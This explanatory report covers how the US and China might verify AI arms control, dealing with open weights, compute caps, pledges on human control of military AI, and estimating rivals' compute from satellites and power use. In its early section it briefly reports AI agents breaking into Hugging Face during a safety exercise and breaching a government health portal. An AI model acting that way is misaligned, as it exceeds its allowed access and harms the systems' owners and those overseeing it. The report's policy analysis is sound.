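# Verifying AI arms control when model weights are open and signals of peaceful intent are cheap

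## What a state needs to know about a rival's AI

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons, or particular uses of them, to make war less likely or less destructive. Most such agreements depend on verification, which means checking whether each party is keeping its word. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, find targets and plan operations. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started to make each other promises about AI. Neither has opened its military systems or its developers' records to the other's inspectors, so each has to judge the other's AI programme and promises largely from outside.

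### Capability, compliance and intention

A government deciding how worried to be about a rival's AI usually wants to know what the rival can do, whether it is keeping a given promise, and what it intends. These questions are easy to confuse because they all bear on how worried the government should be, but a good answer to one may not help answer the others.

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster Voice of America, describes both cases. These cases show that such agents are capable of breaking into other people's systems, but they leave unclear what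 a foreign government should conclude about intention. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Such an intrusion would also reveal nothing about compliance unless the two governments had already agreed on a rule against it.

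Compliance with an agreement can reveal just as little about a rival's other capabilities and its intentions. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of launchers for long-range missiles. Both then fitted several warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed. An American analyst who had confirmed that the Soviet Union was within its launcher limit would still not have known how many warheads it could deliver, or whether it saw the limit as a step towards restraint or as a convenient point to stop adding launchers.

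Even if an analyst knew that China's leaders sincerely want a human being behind every use of force, their commanders might not follow that policy in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. The leaders' sincerity also has no bearing on how good the targeting software is.

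Officials often treat a rival's capability and its intentions as one question. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The warning appears to be about capability, but it also assumes that Beijing would use its lead against the United States. The lead itself is no evidence of that intention.

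### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. A model's output depends on its input and its weights, which are numbers adjusted in training. The weights start out more or less random. The developer's computers feed the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous number of examples. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers or for finishing tasks.

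Running a model is separate from training it. The computer takes a new input, does the arithmetic with the weights fixed, and produces an answer. The developer pays a large sum to train the model before it is of any use, and each run then costs a little more.

Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running one copy takes far fewer, but a military that wants thousands of agents working around the clock also needs many chips. A state with excellent weights but too few chips may therefore be able to do little with them. The chips can be in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the new measures also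 cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Who holds the weights matters as much as who holds the chips. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send it questions and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model privately, and train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Bloomberg reports concern in Washington about Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and cost users a fraction as much.

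The line between open and closed models is not strict, because a developer can gain some of a closed model's skill by training its own model on the closed model's answers, without access to its weights. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies added that the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness".

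A state can examine a rival's AI for itself in broadly two ways. In a technical audit, it directly examines the rival's models, code, training records or data centres, which requires the rival's consent. It can also observe without asking, using what are called national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals. The term comes from the 1972 arms control agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means.

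### Why a state can count missiles but not models

A long-range missile is large. It is built in a factory that satellites can photograph, it sits in a silo or a submarine, and it needs flight tests that a rival can track by radar. A second missile costs about as much as the first, so an arsenal grows at a pace an observer can follow.

If a rival deleted a model's weights in front of inspectors, they would learn only that one copy was gone, not whether others existed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. The file would be two terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and copying it would cost almost nothing and leave the original intact. For an open-weight model, watching the deletion would be pointless because people all over the world already have the file.

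The second difficulty is that civilian and military work share the same hardware and software. The chips that train a customer-service assistant can also train a model for planning air strikes, and quite possibly the same weights, with a little extra training, can serve for both. An inspector with a complete list of a country's data centres would still not know which of them were doing military work at a given time. A state can look for chips, buildings and power lines because they are physical, but it cannot photograph the models that run on the chips.

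### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The American and Chinese governments have held talks related to this problem since at least 2024. That year, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that a person, and not AI, must always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026, at talks in Beijing, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

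Xi then met Trump in Washington, and by 26 September both governments had published accounts of the results. In the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", also on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel "for AI incidents". The Associated Press noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

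The two governments have used different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still speaking two days later of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference may be only a matter of taste, since the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability in nearly everything. Under that definition, a commitment about superintelligence would cover no weapon that any army now has. A careful drafter would want to settle which meaning applies before anyone had a reason to exploit the ambiguity.

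A more serious gap is that neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He also said that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on what it has not heard. Only then can the two agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

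Chinese commentary identified much the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), reports that people involved in the talks on the Chinese side said time had been very short and the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account's own list of unresolved questions includes what counts as a "major risk", which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, which events a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report them.

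Until the two sides specify these details, there is little to comply with. A government that kept quiet after a serious accident would not break any term either side has published.

### The pledge on human control, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next meeting of the two presidents in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks, which said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Each side could share its testing methods without letting the other test its models or see the results, so such an exchange would not necessarily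 provide access.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua. The public record on the Chinese side consists of that general sentence, which does not mention military decisions.

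The account of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him giving the pledge two different scopes. He said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

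These two versions differ considerably. The broad one would seem to forbid a warship's AI-controlled gun that fires on incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, while the narrow one would not cover it, since shooting down a missile is not a major operation in any ordinary sense. The word "involved" is also loose. It applies to an officer who chooses the target and, on a generous reading, to one who watches a screen and could press a stop button. Even the narrow version goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

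No agreed text settles which version the presidents had in mind. VOA reported the following week that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. If that is right, it is also missing from the White House's 20 November fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026). The public basis for the pledge is therefore one cabinet member's spoken account and a compatible but much vaguer Chinese sentence. Outsiders would have trouble checking any version of the pledge, and a remark of this kind is weak evidence of intention because the speaker gives up very little by making it.

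It is also a little odd that the account comes from the Treasury. Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI talks alongside their trade negotiations, and neither has any military command. The Chinese foreign ministry announced in September that the two countries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The pledge could still have substance. The two presidents may well have agreed on something, and officials may yet write it down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, definitions and notification rules are about as much as the dialogue could produce for now.

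The next chance to agree on them was the November round. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and had been working out the agenda and participants. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, gave only the month. Both articles predate the planned meeting, so they can't confirm whether the delegations met. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

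## Which limits can still be checked once weights are public

The Shenzhen pledge covers only one of several limits that Washington and Beijing could place on AI, and some of the others would be much easier to check. A breach that requires thousands of chips is easier to find than one that requires only a new file. The number of capable models that anyone can download also matters, because limiting what a state builds achieves little if it can get something similar for free.

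### What publication changes

A company can withdraw or repair a closed model, or cut off a customer's access to it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with copies that other people hold. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a mid-2025 report from a European think tank, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

The developer also loses control over further training, known as fine-tuning. Users can change the model's behaviour with a fairly small set of new examples, at a small fraction of the original training cost, and without telling the developer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that fine-tuning is "nearly impossible to fully govern" once weights have spread widely.

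Researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning, so that changing one would cost about as much as training it from scratch. Harack and colleagues describe some early success but also drawbacks. Users could no longer train away a safety flaw they discovered, and testers would lose a method for bringing out abilities that a model doesn't show at first.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that training is the best point to control access to AI through hardware, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They write that compute becomes a far less effective point of control once a model is trained.

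### A trillion parameters on eight chips

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is a recent example of a model with public weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, about three weeks after it first let customers use the model through its own service. The model has roughly a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

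If the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, its weights take up 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, a common format for running large models. For the model to answer quickly, the chips running it need to hold all the weights in their own memory. One Nvidia H200, which Bessent described in The Straits Times as the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, has 141 gigabytes. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, and eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights plus 78 gigabytes for the intermediate results of each conversation. All the examples in Mistral's instructions use eight chips. An operator with many users or very long documents would want a second server.

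The model needs less computation than its file size suggests. Mistral divided much of the model into 128 specialised parts, called experts, and each step uses four of them plus one that is always on. Each step therefore uses only about 52 billion parameters, or 5 per cent of the total.

Training Mistral Large 4 took far more hardware than running it does. The German technology magazine t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) puts the number at 3,800 Nvidia chips. NVIDIA's product page *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists 3,000 H200s for its predecessor, Mistral Large 3. t3n's figure is 475 times the number of chips in an eight-chip server. The gap is probably wider for the leading American models, whose developers have much larger stocks of chips. A hall with 3,800 chips draws several megawatts of power, whereas two servers fit in one equipment rack, which satellites will not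 find.

### Limits on building and publishing models

A check can be useful without catching every breach. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a more modest standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Nitze wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

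A cap on training compute, which would forbid any training run above an agreed number of FLOP, can still be checked fairly well once weights are public. A run large enough to break the cap requires thousands of chips, a building and a large power supply. A rival can look for large sites from outside, and chip sellers and power companies hold further records. But the rival cannot easily tell from outside whether a site has trained one enormous model or many smaller ones. The best evidence is the developer's own log of what the chips did, which the rival cannot see.

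Open weights preserve all these traces, but they give a state a way around the cap. It can download a strong model that someone else trained, then use its own compute allowance for fine-tuning. The original developer may be in a country that has not signed the agreement. Mistral is French, so an agreement between the United States and China would not bind it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the more widely a weapon has spread, the more countries have to join an agreement to control it. An agreement could count the compute used to train a downloaded model towards the cap, but inspectors would then have to find out which model an army had started from, and most of the evidence would be on the army's computers.

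Better training methods also weaken a compute cap over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in which the compute needed for a given score halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to whatever ability the cap was meant to prevent, a developer could reach that ability with a sixteenth of the compute after three years, or four halvings. Harack and colleagues add the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split a large run between many small data centres with little loss, in which case there may be no single large building to find. However, Lamberth and Scharre point out that chip controls can tolerate some leaks, because a cheat needs a great many chips for them to be of much use.

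A ban on publishing weights above a set capability would be the easiest of these limits to check, because breaking it is a public act. Anyone can download the file and test it, without inspectors or satellites. But easy detection does not satisfy the second half of Nitze's standard. If the ban is meant to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, a government that notices the upload within the hour may still be too late. The ban also leaves a state free to build whatever it likes in private.

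The threshold would also be hard to define. A model could score below it on the day of release and above it after fine-tuning, so the two governments would have to agree on how hard testers should try to improve a model before measuring it. Weights can also become public through a leak, as happened when LLaMA, a language model that Meta was offering only to selected users, appeared on the message board 4chan. After a similar leak, a foreign government would have to judge whether the weights had been stolen or whether someone had broken the agreement and disguised the release as a theft.

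If a rule requires developers to test models before release, the evidence of compliance is a set of dated records that the developer keeps and may share with a government institute. Other countries would see no obvious sign that a company had skipped the tests. Open weights help because a rival can repeat the tests on the published model and check the declared results. But the rival still can't tell from the weights whether the developer ran the tests before release, or at all.

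A cryptographic hash could close part of that gap. Software calculates this short string of characters from a file, and the string changes completely if even one weight changes. If an independent evaluator published the hash of the model it had tested, anyone could later confirm that the developer had released the same file. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between the models that developers test and those that data centres run.

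The test result would then apply only to that file. Mistral reports from its own tests that its model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it accepts that the model could still make real attacks easier. Because users can try to train such refusals away, even careful tests of the published file may be a poor guide to the version that an attacker or an army is running. Developers also differ in how much they test. CFG noted in 2025 that one company could publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous to release.

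### Limits on use

Governments might also cap how heavily states use models, for example by limiting how many copies a state can run at once. For a closed model, the developer or a cloud company can keep a record of requests. But an army can run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no company sees the requests. A rival can then look only for the chips and the electricity they use.

Suppose an army wants to run 10,000 copies of a model and each copy needs eight chips. The 80,000 chips would make a conspicuous data centre in one place, but 1,000 sites with 80 chips each would look like ordinary server rooms.

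Checks from inside the data centre can be slow, and they cover only the hardware under inspection. Harack and colleagues report that most existing techniques for proving that a computer ran the right model, and ran it correctly, take many times longer than running the model. They suggest having the operator commit to its records first and then checking a random sample. Governments could also forbid the inspected chips to run any unrecognised model, but Harack and colleagues think this may be impractical because so many people use open models.

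A promise to keep humans in control of military action leaves the least evidence of all. The armed forces hold what evidence there is, in the weapon's software and command records. Open weights make this promise only slightly harder to check, because a rival could see very little to begin with. But they do remove the chance that a closed model's developer would notice how a military customer was using it.

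| Limit | Trace that a breach leaves | Who holds the trace | Do open weights weaken the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chips, buildings, power use, training logs | Outsiders can see the largest sites; the developer keeps the logs | Not for new training runs, but a state can avoid the cap by starting from a published model |
| Ban on publishing weights above a set capability | The published file | Everyone | No, though nobody can recall the copies |
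| Testing before release | Missing or false test records | The developer, perhaps a government institute | They make results easier to repeat, but the results may not hold for retrained copies |
| Cap on large-scale running | Chips, power use, records of requests | Data-centre operators, including the army itself | Yes, considerably, because no outside company need see the requests |
| Human control of military action | Weapon software, command records | The armed forces | Slightly; a rival sees little in any case |

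### Why human control is so hard to check

Two drones can look identical even if one selects a target and waits for an operator to approve the strike, while the other selects a target and strikes without approval. The difference could be a single software setting. An inspector with full access might confirm on Monday that a drone waits for approval, and the army could change the setting on Tuesday. Lamberth and Scharre regard this as a basic weakness of inspecting AI weapons, since updating software is much faster than building another missile.

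The Shenzhen pledge's loose wording makes it even harder to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, a commander could authorize an operation and then let the weapons choose their own targets.

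Commanders will also be tempted to skip human approval because waiting for it takes time. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Liao explained that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. American commanders presumably feel the same pressure.

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* proposes a way to inspect such a weapon without reading all its code. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications, firing and other functions. The two governments could agree to open only the subsystems that matter to inspection, which he calls verification zones. The rest would stay secret in quarantine zones, where inspectors would assume that AI might be at work.

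The inspectors would then trace where the firing subsystem gets its instructions. If a command to fire can arrive from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that an AI sent it. The weapon passes if such commands can arrive only along an open path that begins at a human operator's controls. To simplify the tracing, Mittelsteadt would send every instruction through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts some commands and blocks others. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an order to fire from the same source.

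Mittelsteadt acknowledges that few existing weapons would be easy to inspect this way. Their subsystems are often too entangled to separate, the checkpoint could slow the weapons down, and opening any of the code could help hackers. He expects armed forces would have to introduce the design gradually, as they built new weapons.

He also suggests a quicker first check, in which inspectors look for a specialised AI chip in the firing subsystem or a connection from the subsystem to one. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and that may be fast enough for a small drone. As more kinds of equipment include AI chips, finding one will also be weaker evidence of whether a person or the AI decides to fire.

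Mittelsteadt proposes detecting changes after an inspection with the same kind of hash that could identify a tested model. Inspectors would calculate a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash at their next visit, or a device on the weapon could broadcast the hash at intervals. Sharing a hash would not reveal the army's code, because nobody can work back from the hash to the code. Another idea is to monitor the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs and look for unexpected changes. Mittelsteadt presents these as starting points that engineers have yet to test fully.

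The other side could see that a hash had changed, but not what had changed in the software. Lamberth and Scharre worry that an army might improve its software just before a conflict, and that the changed hash would lead its rival to believe it had broken the agreement. They suggest storing the approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. That would also prevent improvements and repairs, a serious drawback because armed forces often update their software.

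Even if all this worked, inspectors could at best show that the order to fire came from the operator's controls. Harack and colleagues point out that a second, remote automated system could be sending the signal. The weapon would then depend on a communications link that an enemy could try to jam, so the rule would still restrict its use somewhat. No hash or checkpoint can show whether a human operator thought about the target or just approved whatever appeared on the screen.

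Harack and colleagues judge that rules on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They think rules for computing in data centres are impossible to verify now but could be verified after the same effort, given monitoring equipment that both sides accept. Verification of weapons and other sensitive mobile devices faces severe political barriers because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. An inspector who learned enough to confirm human control would probably also learn details useful to an enemy.

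One way to reduce that risk is to delay the inspection. In 2013 Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons log their own use. The army could give its rival a hash of each log when the log is made and hand over the log itself much later. The rival could then use the hash to check whether anyone had altered the log. Harack and colleagues think this might deter some abuses even if the inspection comes years later. However, the army would still reveal how it fights, and the rival would have to wait a long time for an answer.

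Recent diplomacy gives little sign that either government would accept such scrutiny. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed the declaration, whose principles included human accountability for AI weapons and, where possible, openness about how states oversee them. The presidents appear to have moved towards accepting human accountability in November, but neither government has offered openness about its oversight.

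Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could instead limit something they can see. If two governments fear swarms of autonomous small drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile for this reason, because a rule against only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, whatever software they use. But a broad ban makes both sides give up weapons that neither would have objected to. Neither approach would help with AI that advises a headquarters or forms part of nuclear command, because a rival would have nothing to observe.

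### Whether open weights defeat control

According to one argument, open weights defeat control because limits on chips and training slow a rival down only until someone publishes a model as good as the one the limits were meant to deny it. Lamberth and Scharre record that open versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months. They conclude that export controls on chips may need matching controls on the most powerful trained models. CFG would still allow open publication, but it wants developers to publish only as much as they can show to be safe.

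Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued the opposite in The Wire China in June 2026. Because anyone can examine open weights, they argue, the two countries could check such models against common standards without having to trust each other. They accept that open models are easy to misuse and are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They also think open weights weaken the idea of a zero-sum race, because people everywhere can use a published model. Its benefits are therefore hard to keep within one country, and governments have more reason to compete over how well they use AI.

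The argument is strongest for dangers that both governments face from other people, such as criminals who use a downloaded model to attack hospitals or power grids. Neither government gains from those attacks, and both can study the model involved. The argument is weaker for military rivalry. A lead of a few months in closed models could still seem worth racing for, and an army's private version of an open model is as hard to inspect as any other secret. Loke and Casper note that the Chinese government values open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, while officials in Washington worry about losing their lead. They warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

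They propose starting with a technical working group, which would not need a treaty. Each country already does some of the work separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's open models for unsafe behaviour, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The group could start by comparing the methods used in the two sets of tests.

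## Estimating a rival's computing power from outside

To learn how much a rival could train or run in private, a government has to estimate the rival's computing power, and it can start without asking the rival. A joint working group on testing would instead tell each government more about models that both can already download. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were verified only by national technical means, which are a country's own monitoring tools, such as satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, borrows the two countries' 1972 promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

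Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five methods for monitoring AI from outside: remote sensing (mainly satellites), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. An analyst can count chips from customs data, but only those that cross a border openly. To estimate the rest, the analyst has to find likely sites, estimate how much electricity each one uses, work out how many chips of which type that electricity could run, and convert the chips into training compute. Each step adds some error, so the result should be a range.

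### Finding a site and estimating its power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation estimates computing power from outside, mostly using public sources. Epoch's researchers start with news reports, company announcements and earlier databases, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

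That search was easier because news reports had already named the county. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds satellite images poorly suited to locating data centres from scratch but much better for following construction at a known site. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments put building permits online. An intelligence agency has better satellites and its own sources, but a rival's military sites will probably leave fewer public documents.

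Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's type, size and fans are a good guide to how much heat it can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its formula gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

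Some of that cooling serves power supplies and lighting, so the researchers divide by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment alone. They then multiply the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, and by 1.4 for most others, to get the peak demand of the whole site.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The actual errors may be slightly larger, since Epoch adjusted its formula using some of the same data it later used to measure the errors. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The formula doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside, though one such building can hold tens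 of thousands of chips.

Other evidence can catch some of these mistakes. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, based on company statements, cooling equipment and other sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Such a comparison is useful only if the sources are independent, so two reports that repeat the same company press release count as one.

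Images can also show whether an announcement is true. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. FAS found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

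A finished data centre changes little from the outside, so ordinary images are a poor guide to whether its chips are running. Thermal images help because a working site gives off heat, but they do not show what the chips are computing. SatVu, which sells such images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can show when a site starts up. Wasil and colleagues also consider infrared promising because the heat is hard to mask.

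### From megawatts to training compute

According to FAS, Colossus has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and everything else on the site. At that ratio, a hypothetical rival's 100 MW site with similar equipment would hold about 67,000 chips.

Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, utilisation is 40 per cent, and the run lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

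The type of chip is often the weakest assumption, because it can't be seen from above. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, which is harder to do when a state keeps its purchases secret. A wrong guess can cause a large error, because some chips do much more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a common unit, on 237 MW of computing equipment. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt as now.

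The table below repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The 71 MW and 140 MW sites represent a 1.4-fold error in either direction.

| Illustrative assumptions | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 100 MW, Colossus-type chips, 40 per cent utilisation | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100 MW, Colossus-type chips, 25 per cent utilisation | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100 MW, chips half as efficient, 25 per cent utilisation | 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
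| 71 MW, chips half as efficient, 25 per cent utilisation | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 140 MW, chips 2.7 times as efficient, 40 per cent utilisation | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so the true value is probably well inside that range.

An analyst can answer some questions even with a range this wide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several draft agreements that would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Under every set of assumptions in the table, the site in the example could exceed either of the two lower caps in 90 days but could not reach the highest. If the cap were 10²⁶, the analyst couldn't tell whether the site could exceed it in that time. Under the assumptions in the first row, a longer run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP after about 14 months.

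The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an operation. Chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely. Epoch AI puts the H100's speed at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and believes most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit speed would double every figure in the table and push the highest one above 10²⁷.

### Electricity, trade and people

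Electricity records can support or contradict an estimate based on cooling. A data centre's demand is high and nearly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures that identify 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

A foreign government would also have trouble getting the records. Wasil and colleagues suggest using espionage or devices that measure activity on the power grid. They think total energy use could give a rough estimate of FLOP, though perhaps only accurate enough to catch large violations. Economists have similarly compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated.

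Trade and sales records reveal more about who owns chips than where they are. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but its catalogue of data centres then accounted for only 15 per cent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

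A sudden rise in chip imports, far beyond what a country's known data centres need, would be a warning sign. Unusual purchases of AI hardware could be another, and Wasil and colleagues suggest having banks flag them and compare them with customs records. Smuggling weakens both kinds of evidence. The American think tank CNAS concludes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling to China has probably been large enough to undermine US controls significantly. Epoch AI is very uncertain how much smuggling goes undetected and how many of the missing chips reached China.

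Public procurement notices can show what a military wants to buy. The American think tank FDD (2026) reports that China's military increasingly seeks US chips. But a request for chips does not prove that anyone delivered them, and a military may publish only its less sensitive purchases.

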